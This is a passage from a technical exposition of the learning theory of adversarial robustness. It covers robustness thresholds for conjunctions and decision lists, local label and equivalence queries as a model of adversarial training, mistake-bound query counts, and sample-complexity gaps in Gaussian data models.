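- If L is large, the learner may keep unnecessary words, but the adversary can rarely exploit them. To cause a mistake, the adversary must produce a message that contains the whole true list, and most messages lack too many of its words. If L is at least (8/η²)·ln(1/ε) and ρ is at most ηL/2, this is possible for at most a fraction ε of messages.

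When ρ is of order log n, the two cases can be divided at a length proportional to log n + log(1/ε). The factor 1/η^(L+1) is then polynomial in n and 1/ε for every list the learner has to find exactly.

Suppose the distribution is uniform, with n = 1,000, ρ = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The adversary can complete a 30-word list in only 4.9% of messages, which is below ε, so lists of 30 or more words are safe. For lists of up to 29 words, the learner needs at most 2^30·ln(100,000) examples, or about 12 billion. The general constants in the proof would give a bound of about 10^30. The lower bound for ρ = 10 is about 363,000 examples, far below both upper bounds.

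### Decision lists and decision trees

A 1-decision list is a sequence of rules such as "if bit 4 is 1, output 0; otherwise, if bit 9 is 0, output 1", ending with a default output. The first rule whose condition holds determines the label. A k-decision list allows conditions that combine up to k bits with AND.

Suppose that two 1-decision lists, h and c, disagree on an input that each decides within its first t rules. They then disagree on every input with the same values for the bits those rules test. There are at most 2t such bits, so the ordinary error of h is at least η^(2t). If a learner achieves a lower error, h can only be wrong on inputs that get past rule t in one of the two lists. To produce such an input, the adversary has to make the first t conditions of that list fail at once. With t proportional to log n + log(1/ε), the adversary can seldom do this, and η^(2t) is still only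 polynomially small. A standard PAC learner for decision lists is therefore a robust learner if it is run with a target error below η^(2t).

In ordinary learning, one can reduce k-decision lists to 1-decision lists by introducing a new variable for every combination of k bits. This doesn't work against an adversary, because flipping a few of the original bits can change many of the new variables.

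Gourdeau and colleagues instead describe the error region directly. It consists of polynomially many pieces, each defined by a formula that joins clauses of at most k terms with AND. For each formula, they collect as many clauses as they can with no variable in common. There are two possibilities:

- If there are many such clauses, a random input usually violates a lot of them, and each flip can repair at most one. The adversary can seldom make the whole formula true.
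- If there are few, consider every possible setting of their variables. Every other clause shares a variable with one of them, so fixing these variables either satisfies it or leaves at most k − 1 terms. The same argument then applies to the shorter clauses.

The sample size is polynomial for every fixed k, but the exponents can be very large. With the explicit constants in Gourdeau's thesis, the ordinary error must be below ε raised to the power (8(1 + α)^(2k))^k. For k = 3 and the uniform distribution, this exponent is 512³, or about 134 million, so the general theorem is useful only as a proof that a polynomial bound exists. She obtains much smaller exponents for 2-decision lists and for lists whose conditions contain no negations.

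A decision tree tests one bit at each branching point and gives a label at the end of each path. If two trees have s nodes in total and the ordinary error between them is polynomially small in s, n and 1/ε, then the robust risk is again below ε for ρ = log n. The proof resembles the one for 1-decision lists, with the depth of a path replacing the position of a rule. This result is weaker because nobody knows whether decision trees are PAC learnable from random examples. It does give robust learning where an ordinary learner exists, such as for monotone decision trees under the uniform distribution.

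### Robustness thresholds

Gourdeau defines the robustness threshold of a class, for a given family of distributions, as a budget ρ(n) that an efficient robust learner can handle, while no efficient learner can handle a budget that grows faster than ρ(n). Her main results are:

| Class | Distributions | Robustness threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-trivial class | all | 0 |
| Monotone conjunctions | log-Lipschitz | log n |
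| k-decision lists, fixed k | log-Lipschitz | log n |
| Parity functions | log-Lipschitz | n |
| Majority functions | uniform | n |

Parity and majority functions have the highest possible threshold because a learner can find the target exactly. Any two different parity functions disagree on at least a fraction η of inputs, so a proper learner with error below η must return the target itself. A majority function outputs the more common value among a subset of the bits. Under the uniform distribution, each bit in this subset has a correlation of at least √(2/(πn)) with the label, which is about 0.025 for n = 1,000, and the other bits have none. A constant multiple of n·log(n/δ) examples is enough to identify the subset by estimating these correlations.

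These functions are sensitive to small changes in the input, which would make them hard to learn robustly under the constant-in-the-ball definition. Under the exact definition, this sensitivity can help, because a wrong hypothesis makes errors that show up in random data. Long conjunctions are harder to learn because the errors of a wrong hypothesis are too rare to appear in the random data.

For linear classifiers under log-Lipschitz distributions, the threshold is at most log n, because the class contains the monotone conjunctions. Gourdeau's 2023 thesis leaves open whether it equals log n. She solves the special case where the distribution is uniform and every weight is −1, 0 or 1, using the same method as for majorities.

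Gourdeau also asks whether every sample-efficient PAC learner can withstand a budget of log n under the uniform distribution. An example with Hamming codes shows that the answer is no unless the class satisfies some further condition. Suppose strings of 1,270 bits are divided into ten blocks of 127. Let c₁ label every string 0, and let c₂ label a string 1 only if all ten blocks belong to the Hamming code. At most one flip per block turns any string into one that c₂ labels 1, so R(c₁, c₂) = 100% for ρ = 10, which is just below log₂ n. But c₂ labels only one string in 2^70 as 1, so no realistic random sample would distinguish it from c₁. With longer strings divided into about log n blocks, no polynomial sample size is enough, although ordinary learning of this two-member class is trivial. A positive answer would therefore have to restrict the shape of the error regions, and Gourdeau suggests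 studying how "nice" sets expand.

### Why constant-in-the-ball robustness can need fewer samples

In the constant-in-the-ball realizable setting, bagging needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, for every distribution. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the two definitions differ in what the learner must achieve and what information it receives.

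In the two-dictator example, one flip can change the output of any dictator on any input. Every dictator therefore has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100%, and the problem is not realizable in the sense that bagging requires. The agnostic guarantee still applies, but it only ensures a risk close to that of the best dictator, which is also 100%, so every hypothesis satisfies it.

The lower bound for conjunctions also depends on the definition of risk. Suppose the true list contains 20 of 100 words, ρ = 10, the distribution is uniform, and h labels a message 1 only if it contains all 100 words. The constant-in-the-ball risk of h is about one in a million, because h almost never labels any point of U(x) 1 and the true label of x is almost always 0. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is 58.8%, because the adversary can add all the missing words from the true list to that share of messages, and h still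 outputs 0. A learner can find such a hypothesis from a small sample, but it succeeds only under the constant-in-the-ball definition.

The learner also has less information under the exact definition, because it cannot compute a hypothesis's robust loss on the training sample. In the dictator example, the average robust loss of c₁ on the sample is 0 if c₁ is the target and 1 if c₂ is. A single example would therefore determine the robust risk of c₁ if the learner knew the true label of a perturbed point.

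If no allowed change alters the true label, the two definitions coincide and the target has no robust risk, so the sample bounds for bagging also apply under the exact definition. The impossibility proof always violates this condition. Since c₁ and c₂ agree at z and disagree at z′, one of them must change its label between the two points, and the adversary can move from z to z′ with a single flip.

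Robust learning may take more computing time even when it needs no more examples. Gourdeau and colleagues prove this under both definitions, starting from a class that no efficient algorithm can learn. They build new inputs by repeating each bit 2ρ + 1 times and appending the true label as one extra bit. An ordinary learner can output this last bit, but the adversary may flip it, so a robust learner has to solve the original hard problem. An adversary within the budget cannot change the majority value in any block, so the true label stays the same. For a finite class C, (ln|C| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are therefore still enough, up to a constant factor, if computing time is unlimited.

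## What counterexamples near the training points add

Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, every non-trivial class has some distribution on which a learner with only random examples fails, because it never sees the true labels of perturbed points. Adversarial training also uses the points that an attack finds near the training examples. Learning theory models this source of information as an oracle that always answers one type of question correctly. A bound now covers both the number m of random examples and the number of questions, called queries.

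### Two kinds of local query

Two oracles were standard long before research on evasion attacks. With a membership query, the learner chooses a point z and receives its true label c(z). With an equivalence query, the learner submits a hypothesis h, and the oracle either confirms that h equals c everywhere or returns a point where they differ. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner with both oracles can identify any finite automaton exactly with a reasonable number of queries.

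Membership queries can be hard to answer in practice. In 1992 Baum and Lang tried them on handwritten characters with human labellers, but the algorithm often generated characters that the labellers found meaningless. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade therefore proposed the local membership query (LMQ) in 2013. With an LMQ, the learner may ask for the label of a point z only if z lies within a query radius λ of some training example, where it is more likely to resemble real data.

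*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) introduced the local equivalence query (LEQ). The learner submits a hypothesis h and a training point x. If h agrees with c at every point within λ of x, the oracle confirms this. Otherwise, it returns a counterexample, a point z within that distance where h(z) ≠ c(z). When λ = ρ, the answer gives the exact-in-the-ball robust loss of h at x.

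Gourdeau writes that using these oracles "can be viewed as a form of adversarial training", because an adversary who can find points near x where h is wrong acts as an imperfect LEQ oracle. The learner corrects h at those points and queries the oracle again, as adversarial training alternates between attacking and refitting.

### Label queries do not help with conjunctions

Suppose a spam rule may require some words and forbid others, such as "contains *prize* but not *meeting*". Under the uniform distribution, Gourdeau and colleagues prove that learning these conjunctions robustly still takes a number of examples and LMQs that is exponential in ρ, whatever the query radius. Their proof counts how many rules each label can eliminate:

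1. Take two lists of 2ρ words with no word in common. Requiring or forbidding each word on a list gives 4^ρ possible rules for that list. Choose one rule at random from each list and call them c₁ and c₂.
2. Every message satisfies exactly one of the 4^ρ rules for each list. If a message has the label 0, this excludes at most one rule per list, so it eliminates at most a fraction 2/4^ρ of the pairs (c₁, c₂).
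3. After 4^ρ/4 messages, at least half of the pairs still label all of them 0. The learner then cannot tell c₁ from c₂.
4. The robust risk of c₁ against c₂ is nearly 50%, as it was for rules that only require words. If a coin toss decides which of the two is the target, the learner's expected robust risk is at least about 12.5%.

The count in step 2 is the same whether the message was random or chosen by the learner. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help either, because those answers give no guidance as long as they are all 0. For ρ = 10 the limit of 4^ρ/4 is 262,144 messages, and for ρ = 20 it is about 275 billion. Gourdeau and colleagues state the result more cautiously, as lower bounds of 2^ρ examples and 2^(ρ−1) queries. In either form, an efficient learner can handle a budget of at most order log n. The result extends to larger classes such as decision lists and linear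 classifiers.

The argument doesn't work for monotone conjunctions, which can only require words, because each list then gives just one rule. With an unlimited query radius, these rules are easy to learn in n queries. The learner starts with the message that contains every word and removes one word at a time, and the label changes to 0 exactly when the missing word belongs to the rule. Whether a small query radius also makes them easier to learn is an open question.

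LMQs are very effective for learning parity functions. The learner can flip each bit of a single example in turn and see whether the label changes, which reveals the whole target after n queries. Awasthi and colleagues also showed that queries of radius about log n make decision trees of moderate size learnable in the ordinary sense under distributions with independent bits.

### Why one counterexample can be worth many labels

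A singleton is a function that labels exactly one string 1 and all others 0. Suppose D always produces the same string x, and the target is a singleton whose positive string lies in U(x). A hypothesis with low robust risk must identify that string, since a single error in U(x) gives a robust risk of 100%.

With label queries, the learner has to test the strings in U(x) one by one, and nearly every answer is 0. For n = 100, U(x) contains a manageable 5,051 strings when ρ = 2 but about 1.9 × 10^13 when ρ = 10. With one LEQ, the learner submits the hypothesis "every string is 0" and the oracle returns the positive string.

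The class has 2^100 members, so by the usual counting argument, about 1,480 random examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 under any distribution. The learner submits the all-zero hypothesis to the oracle at each training point. The oracle either returns the positive string or confirms that the hypothesis has no robust loss on the sample. Either way, the learner needs at most 1,480 queries.

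A confirmation is also very informative, because it shows that h is correct at every point of U(x). In ordinary learning, random examples can replace equivalence queries. If h makes no mistakes on 93 fresh examples, the learner can conclude with 99% confidence that h's error is at most 5%. To check the robust loss this way, the learner would need the label of every point in each U(x).

### The query radius must match the budget

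LEQs lose their value if the adversary's radius ρ is larger than the query radius λ. Suppose D always produces the empty message, and consider two monotone conjunctions, c₁, which requires the first ρ words of the vocabulary, and c₂, which requires the first ρ + 1. Every message within distance λ of the empty one has fewer than ρ words, so both rules label it 0, and no number of LEQs of radius λ can distinguish them. But the adversary can add exactly the first ρ words, and the rules disagree on the resulting message. If the target is chosen between the two rules by a coin toss, the learner's robust risk is therefore at least 50% on average.

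Gourdeau and colleagues extend this to any class containing two concepts that agree throughout some ball of radius λ and disagree elsewhere. One can shift the centre of the ball towards a point of disagreement until that point is within distance ρ of the centre but still more than λ away. Two different parity functions never agree throughout a ball, since flipping a bit that only one of them uses changes only one of their labels. The impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to parities, and λ = 1 is enough to learn them against an adversary with any budget.

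Raising λ above ρ can increase the number of queries the learner needs. Suppose the target copies one unknown bit, D always produces the all-zeros string, and ρ = 1. If the learner submits "always 0" when λ = 1, the only counterexample is the string whose single 1 is at the unknown position, so one query identifies the target. When λ = n, the oracle may instead return the all-ones string, which has the label 1 whichever bit the target copies. Gourdeau proves that the learner then needs at least about log₂ n queries.

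When λ = ρ, a learner can perform robust ERM for the exact-in-the-ball loss. The target itself has no robust loss on any example, so the problem is always realizable, provided the class contains the target. For a finite class, (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. For an infinite class, Gourdeau and colleagues use the VC dimension of the functions

x ↦ 1[∃z ∈ U(x): c(z) ≠ h(z)],

where c and h range over all possible targets and hypotheses. If this dimension is d_E, the sample size is of order (d_E·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

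Like the adversarial VC dimension for constant-in-the-ball robustness, d_E can be smaller than the ordinary d. If ρ = n on bit strings, every U(x) is the whole space, so each hypothesis has loss 1 on all inputs or on none. Then d_E = 1, and one example is enough. The difficulty is entirely in the queries, because the learner has to identify the target exactly.

### How many rounds the training loop takes

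To bound the number of queries, Gourdeau and colleagues use online learning, in which a learner predicts the label of one point at a time, sees the true label and updates its hypothesis after a mistake. A mistake bound M limits its total number of errors on any sequence of points, even one chosen by an adversary. The robust learner works as follows:

1. Draw m random examples and take the online learner's initial hypothesis h.
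2. Submit h to the LEQ oracle at each training point in turn.
3. If the oracle returns a counterexample z, give z and its true label to the online learner, which updates h. Then start again from the first training point.
4. Stop when the oracle has confirmed the same h at all m points.

There are only two labels, so the learner knows that the true label of z is the opposite of h(z). Every counterexample is a mistake by the online learner, so there are at most M of them. Each pass over the data uses at most m queries. At most M passes end in a counterexample, and one final pass ends in success, for a total of at most

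m·(M + 1)

queries. (Gourdeau gives the bound as m·M, which leaves out the final pass.) The resulting hypothesis has no robust loss on the training set. It is therefore a robust ERM, and the sample bounds apply to it.

A mistake bound also limits the number of rounds in the simple adversarial training loop, because every round but the last produces at least one mistake. This limit requires the learner to update its hypothesis by a method that has such a bound. A learner that only fits all the stored points may take much longer.

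The best achievable mistake bound is the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of rounds an adversary can guarantee in a game against the learner. In each round, the adversary names a point, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary declares the prediction wrong. The adversary may do this only while some member of the class fits all the labels declared so far. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm achieves this bound by always predicting the label whose remaining candidates have the larger Littlestone dimension. The algorithm is often far too slow to run. It can also output functions outside the class, in which case the sample size has to account for this larger set of hypotheses.

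An efficient algorithm for conjunctions needs far fewer than m·(M + 1) queries. It is the textbook learner for monotone conjunctions, except that it starts with a rule that both requires and forbids every word. As before, it deletes the conditions that a message labelled 1 violates, so it can only err by answering 0 when the true label is 1. Each counterexample therefore has the label 1 and leads the learner to delete at least one of the 2n conditions. Deletions cannot create new errors, so the learner never needs to recheck a training point that the oracle has confirmed. It therefore makes at most m + 2n queries.

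With n = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this means about 2,290 examples and 2,490 queries for every distribution and budget ρ. The lower bound with random examples alone was about 380 billion examples at ρ = 20, even under the uniform distribution.

The dependence on n is unavoidable. Gourdeau shows that if the adversary can win L rounds of Littlestone's game using only points in one perturbation set, then for some distribution a learner needs at least (L − 1)/2 counterexamples on average. For conjunctions with ρ ≥ 2, L is at least n, so with n = 100 words that minimum is about 50.

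The Winnow algorithm learns linear classifiers on bit strings by multiplying or dividing weights after each mistake. Its mistake bound is of order W²·log n when the classifier's weights and threshold are integers whose absolute values add up to at most W. The bound is useful when few words matter, because it grows only logarithmically with the vocabulary size n.

### Thresholds on the real line

The query bound is useless for classes with infinite Littlestone dimension, which include even thresholds on a line. Suppose that D always produces x = 0, that ρ = 1, and that the true cut-off a lies between −1 and 1. The learner must find a exactly, because any other cut-off mislabels the points between it and a. Some of those points lie in U(0), so the robust risk is 100%.

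The oracle can return a point very close to the learner's cut-off, so the learner learns little more than which side of it the true threshold a is on. Each query then gives about one binary digit of a, which can have infinitely many. Gourdeau proves that for some distribution every robust learner of thresholds needs an infinite expected number of queries. The same is true of linear classifiers in any dimension, since they include thresholds.

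The problem disappears if the classes are far enough apart, but the gap must separate the perturbed points as well as the data. The first version of the 2022 paper required a gap only at the data, and Gourdeau and colleagues later published a correction with an example where that is not enough. Suppose the inputs are −1 and 1, the true cut-off is 0 and ρ = 1.5. Each input is at distance 1 from the cut-off, but both perturbation sets contain all the points from −0.5 to 0.5, so the oracle can return counterexamples around 0 indefinitely.

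Gourdeau and colleagues also study an adversary with limited precision τ. This adversary can use a point z only if the ball of radius τ around z lies inside U(x) and h and c each give a single label throughout that ball, with the two labels different. Once the learner's cut-off is close enough to a, no valid counterexample remains. For thresholds between 0 and B, the best mistake bound is about log₂(B/τ) − 1, which is 9 when B = 1 and τ = 1/1,024.

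### Linear classifiers in n dimensions

With precision τ, the perceptron algorithm gives a bound for linear classifiers, or halfspaces, in n dimensions. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and suppose that the target's boundary passes through the origin and has a normal vector v of length 1. The perceptron starts with weights w = 0 and, after each mistake on a point z with label y, adds y·z to w. If every perturbed point has Euclidean length at most B, the number of mistakes M satisfies the following:

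- Every counterexample is at least τ from the target's boundary, since c gives a single label throughout the ball around it. Each update therefore raises w·v by at least τ, so w·v ≥ Mτ.
- The perceptron updates only when y(w·z) ≤ 0. Each update therefore raises the squared length of w by at most B², so the length of w is at most B√M.

Since w·v cannot exceed the length of w, Mτ ≤ B√M, which gives

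M ≤ B²/τ².

So the query bound is about m·B²/τ². Adding a constant coordinate to every input allows boundaries that do not pass through the origin, and raises M by at most a factor of 4.

An image of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1 has a Euclidean norm of at most 28. With B = 28 and τ = 0.1, the learner may receive up to 78,400 counterexamples, and with m = 10,000 training images it may need about 784 million queries. Halving τ quadruples both numbers.

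The sample size depends on d_E, the VC dimension of the exact robust losses. Two halfspaces c and h disagree on a pair of wedges, and the loss at x is 1 if some z within Euclidean distance ρ of x lies in one of them. This condition is a short formula with a few polynomial inequalities and the phrase "there exists a z". A theorem of Renegar turns it into a formula without z, but with up to 10^(Cn²) inequalities of degree up to 10^(C′n), for constants C and C′. By a theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum, a class defined by such formulas with k real parameters has a VC dimension of at most

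2k·log₂(8e · degree · number of inequalities).

The two halfspaces have k = 2n + 2 parameters, and the logarithm is of order n², so d_E is at most of order n³. Gourdeau and colleagues give the resulting sample size as order (n³ + log(1/δ))/ε.

For 784 pixels and ε = 0.05, n³/ε is almost 10 billion. Gourdeau considers the bound quite loose, and a direct calculation suggests the same. The point of a wedge nearest to x is either x, a point on one of the two faces or a point on the edge where they meet. In each case, a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of fixed degree determine whether that point is within ρ of x. Applying Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem to these inequalities gives a d_E of order n, the same order as for constant-in-the-ball robustness.

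Limited precision is a reasonable assumption for digital data, but it weakens the guarantee because it also limits the attacker at test time. The learned halfspace may still be wrong in a thin region near the true boundary, where a more precise attacker could find errors. On bit strings, the assumption can make the problem trivial. For example, with parity functions and τ ≥ 1, every ball contains points of both classes, so no counterexample is valid.

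Digital images also allow a bound on mistakes without this assumption. With 256 values per pixel, there are 256^784 images, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma halfspaces can label them in at most about 2^4,900,000 ways. A learner that predicts by majority vote among the labellings not yet ruled out eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most about 4.9 million mistakes. But no computer could keep track of that many labellings.

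### The perfect attack oracle

For constant-in-the-ball robustness, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro defined a perfect attack oracle in 2021. The learner submits a hypothesis h and a training example (x, y). The oracle confirms that h labels every point of U(x) y, or returns a point z with h(z) ≠ y. It compares h with the label of the original point, while an LEQ compares h with the true label of the perturbed point. For an image of a 3, the two oracles accept different counterexamples:

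| h(z) | True label c(z) | Perfect attack oracle | LEQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | counterexample | counterexample |
| 5 | 5 | counterexample | no error |
| 3 | 5 | no error | counterexample |

An LEQ gives the learner information about c that the training set doesn't contain. If the learner knows U, a perfect attack oracle only saves computation, because the learner could in principle compute h(z) for every z in U(x) and compare it with y. If the learner doesn't know U, the oracle provides new information, and Montasser studies it as a way to learn under unknown perturbations. Label queries have no use in this setting, since the only label that matters is y.

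In the realizable setting, the argument with the online learner works for this oracle as well. Some member of H labels all the perturbed points correctly in the constant-in-the-ball sense, so the counterexamples with their copied labels form a sequence to which the mistake bound applies. Gourdeau and colleagues also report a bound from the 2021 paper that uses the 2019 boosting learner. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs

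(d·d*² + log(1/δ))/ε

examples and 2^(d²·d*²·log²d*) times the Littlestone dimension in queries. For d = d* = 3, the exponential factor is already about 10^61, ignoring constants.

Bagging can reduce both the sample size and the number of attack queries if H has an online learner that always outputs members of H and has a finite mistake bound M. The query loop then computes a robust ERM on any resample without knowing U, and bagging needs only about d* + log(1/δ) of these ERMs. The sample size falls to order (d + log(1/δ))/ε. The number of queries to the perfect attack is at most of order (d* + log(1/δ))·m·(M + 1), which is not exponential in d or d* unless M is.

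### How close real attacks and labellers come

Ordinary adversarial training approximates the perfect attack oracle. Every counterexample z that PGD reports is genuine, because the training program can check it by evaluating h(z). But when PGD finds no counterexample, one may still exist. Only a proof that h assigns the label y to every point in U(x) is as reliable as the oracle's confirmation.

The mistake bound still holds when the search is imperfect, because no attack can produce more than M genuine counterexamples. But if a weak attack misses the remaining counterexamples, the loop stops too early and the theorem no longer bounds the robust risk.

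To approximate an LEQ, the learner also needs the true label of z, which a person could supply for each z that PGD finds. If the network outputs 5 and the person still sees a 3, z is a counterexample, but if the person also sees a 5, the network is right. PGD looks only for points where the output differs from y, so this procedure never finds the errors in the last row of the table, where the image has become a 5 and the network still outputs 3. A search like that of Tramèr and colleagues, which moves an image towards a different digit, can find such errors, so a good approximation of the LEQ oracle for images would need both kinds of search.

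People answer label queries best when the perturbed image clearly belongs to one class. Near the boundary between two classes, they may disagree, and c(z) may not be well defined. This is a serious limitation because a mistake bound assumes correct labels. One message wrongly labelled 1 can make the algorithm for conjunctions permanently delete conditions that belong to the true rule.

The number of human labels could be small for simple classes. With 100 words, the conjunction algorithm receives at most 101 counterexamples, since the first one deletes exactly 100 of the 200 conditions. A person would have to label only those and any false alarms. Confirmations are much harder to obtain, because nobody can label every image in U(x). If c is known to be constant on U(x), a proof that h assigns y to every point in U(x) confirms an LEQ, but in that case the two definitions of robustness coincide.

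A program that computes the true label is a better labeller than a person. For malware, one can run an altered file in an isolated environment and observe whether it still attacks, though malicious code may hide its behaviour there. The target may also be another trained model. Gourdeau cites work that uses membership and equivalence queries to extract automata from recurrent neural networks and to verify networks with binary weights. In such cases, one can answer any label query by running the target network. It may even be possible to compare two small networks exactly throughout U(x), which would give a true LEQ oracle. This oracle would only establish robustness relative to the target network, including any mistakes that network makes.

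## Data models in which robustness costs more samples

A bound that holds for every distribution must cover the hardest one. On a particular distribution, ordinary learning may need far fewer examples than the bound gives, but robust learning may not. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that this happens for data as simple as two overlapping clouds of points. All robust errors below use the constant-in-the-ball definition.

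### Two Gaussian clouds

In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input of class y is the point yθ plus independent normal noise in each of its n coordinates. The unknown vector θ has length √n, so a typical coordinate of θ has size 1. The noise has standard deviation σ, equal to a constant times n^(1/4), so a single coordinate reveals little about the class, but all n together identify it almost perfectly.

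For ordinary accuracy, one example (x, y) can be enough. The learner sets w = yx, which is θ plus noise, and classifies new inputs by the sign of w·x. The noise mostly cancels in the product w·θ, which is about n, while the length of w is about √(n(1 + σ²)). The classifier errs when the noise in a new input outweighs the signal, which takes a normal deviation of about

√n / (σ√(1 + σ²))

standard deviations. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has n = 3,072 values, so √n is about 55.4. With σ = 4, the formula gives 3.4 standard deviations, or an error below 0.1%.

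An ℓ∞ attack with budget ρ lowers the margin by ρ‖w‖₁, and noise does not cancel in ‖w‖₁, because every coordinate adds its absolute value. To reduce the noise, the learner can average yᵢxᵢ over m examples. Then ‖w‖₁ is at most about n√(1 + σ²/m), and the average margin under attack is positive if

m > ρ²σ²/(1 − ρ²).

Since σ² is of order √n, this is of order ρ²√n examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for budgets up to 1/4, this many examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1% with high probability. For budgets below about n^(−1/4)/4, a single example is still enough.

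If every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1 and σ = 4, the averaging classifier has roughly these errors for n = 3,072:

| Examples m | No attack | ρ = 1/4 | ρ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | 28% | 98% |
| 5 | practically 0 | under 0.1% | 12% |
| 10 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.2% |

A learner that knew θ would have a robust error of about two in a trillion at ρ = 1/2, so a robust classifier exists. The only difficulty is finding it from few examples.

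### Why no other learner avoids the cost

Averaging is a crude method, but Schmidt and colleagues show that a cleverer one could save at most a logarithmic factor. Their proof draws θ at random, with independent standard normal coordinates, and considers what a learner can know about it:

1. After m examples, the best estimate of θ is the average of the yᵢxᵢ, multiplied by m/(σ² + m). Call it t. Its coordinates are normal with standard deviation √(m/(σ² + m)), so they are small when m is much smaller than σ².
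2. Given the training data, a new input of class y follows a normal distribution around yt.
3. If no coordinate of t is larger than ρ, the adversary can subtract yt from the input. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on 0, and any classifier is wrong half the time on average.

The largest of n standard normal variables is at most 2√(2·ln n) in size with probability at least 1 − 1/n. It follows that every learner has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/n) if

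m ≤ ρ²σ²/(8·ln n),

which is of order ρ²√n/ln n. Unlimited computing time does not help, and neither does a richer hypothesis class. The adversary does not even need to know the classifier, since it applies one fixed shift to each class.

The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows with n, but it estimates that number poorly for small images. With the explicit constant in the paper, the upper bound is 64ρ²√n, or 222 examples for n = 3,072 and ρ = 1/4. The proof assumes σ ≤ n^(1/4)/32, which is about 0.23 here, and with so little noise one example would be enough. For σ = 4 and the same n, the lower bound is about 0.016 examples, so it doesn't rule out any sample size. If σ grows as n^(1/4) from there, the lower bound reaches one example only when n exceeds 60 million.

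### Binary inputs and thresholding

The number of extra samples that robustness requires also depends on the shape of the noise. In a second model, every coordinate of x is +1 or −1. Each class y = ±1 has a corner point yθ, and each coordinate of an input matches its class's corner with probability ½ + τ. Schmidt and colleagues let τ shrink as n^(−1/4), which makes ordinary learning about as hard as in the Gaussian model.

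When n = 3,072 and τ = 1/6, each coordinate agrees with probability 2/3, and one example again gives a linear classifier with an ordinary error below 1%. But once ρ exceeds 3τ = 0.5, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data the learner has. For smaller budgets of the same order as τ, learning a robust linear classifier takes on the order of √n examples, up to logarithmic factors.

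A non-linear thresholding step before classification removes the difficulty. It replaces each coordinate with +1 if it is at least 0 and with −1 otherwise. An adversary with a budget below 1 can move a coordinate from 1 to 0.1, for example, but cannot change its sign, so thresholding restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has the same error with or without an attack. Thresholding does not solve the problem in the Gaussian model, where many coordinates lie close to 0 and a small change flips their sign.

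MNIST images are nearly black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues expected thresholding to help there. They replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholding filters, and the network then needed significantly fewer training images to become robust. At ρ = 0.1, the filters made even an ordinarily trained network almost as robust as the best available at the time. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, the filters made no significant difference. The original MNIST network could in principle have learned such filters, so the benefit came from building in knowledge that it would otherwise have had to learn from data.

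### The image experiments

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. For each sample size, they recorded the best accuracy across several training budgets and network sizes, using 20 steps of PGD as the attack. On all three datasets, the networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without an attack.

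Part of this difference is unavoidable. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so the same percentage is harder to reach under attack. The SVHN curves are better evidence because clean accuracy stopped improving at a sample size where robust accuracy was still rising. Beyond that size, additional images mainly improved robustness.

A network adversarially trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set resisted PGD attacks on nearly all training images but on only 47% of test images, although it classified about 87% of clean test images correctly. On MNIST, the gap between training and test robust accuracy was small, with about 90% robust accuracy on the test set. Because the CIFAR-10 network could fit the training set robustly, Schmidt and colleagues suspected that the dataset was too small for the methods of the time.

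It is less certain that the Gaussian lower bound explains this. The bound averages over all directions θ, so a learner with prior knowledge about θ could need fewer examples. Real images may also have less noise than data from the model. Schmidt and colleagues raise both possibilities and suggest building more prior knowledge into networks.

### Why the distribution-free rates still hold

In the worst case over distributions, bagging robust ERMs needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This is compatible with robust learning needing more examples in the Gaussian model, though Hanneke and Shaeiri find the contrast striking. Linear classifiers without an offset have VC dimension n, so the distribution-free bound is of order n/ε for both kinds of learning. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, that is about 307,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. Both kinds of learning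 needed far fewer in the Gaussian example, where ordinary learning took one example and robust learning took ten at ρ = 1/2.

Ordinary learning needs close to the number of samples given by the distribution-free bound only on unfavorable distributions, such as one that puts most of its probability on a single point and spreads the rest over n shattered points. Most examples from such a distribution repeat a point already seen, and a new point gives no information about the labels of the others. In the Gaussian model, every example gives information about all of θ. An adversary who makes each coordinate of θ matter more removes some of this advantage, but cannot raise the number of samples needed above the distribution-free bound.

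By the same bound, if some linear classifier has almost no robust risk, robust learning at a fixed ε needs at most order n examples. This is at most order n times as many as standard learning needs when one example is enough. Schmidt and colleagues left open whether any natural distribution has a gap wider than √n.

### Unlabelled data in the Gaussian model

The additional examples in the Gaussian model do not need labels. Inputs without labels form two clouds centred on θ and −θ, so a large number of them reveals the line through the two centres, and one labelled example then tells which end is positive. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, analyse a simple way to exploit this, called self-training:

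1. Average yᵢxᵢ over the labelled examples to get a first classifier w₁.
2. Give each unlabelled input the label that w₁ predicts for it.
3. Average again, over the unlabelled inputs with these predicted labels, to get the final classifier w₂.

The average is still useful when many of the predicted labels are wrong. If a third of them are wrong, the correct labels contribute ⅔θ to the average and the wrong ones −⅓θ, which leaves ⅓θ plus noise. Shrinking θ by a constant factor does not change any prediction, and the noise becomes small as the number of unlabelled inputs grows.

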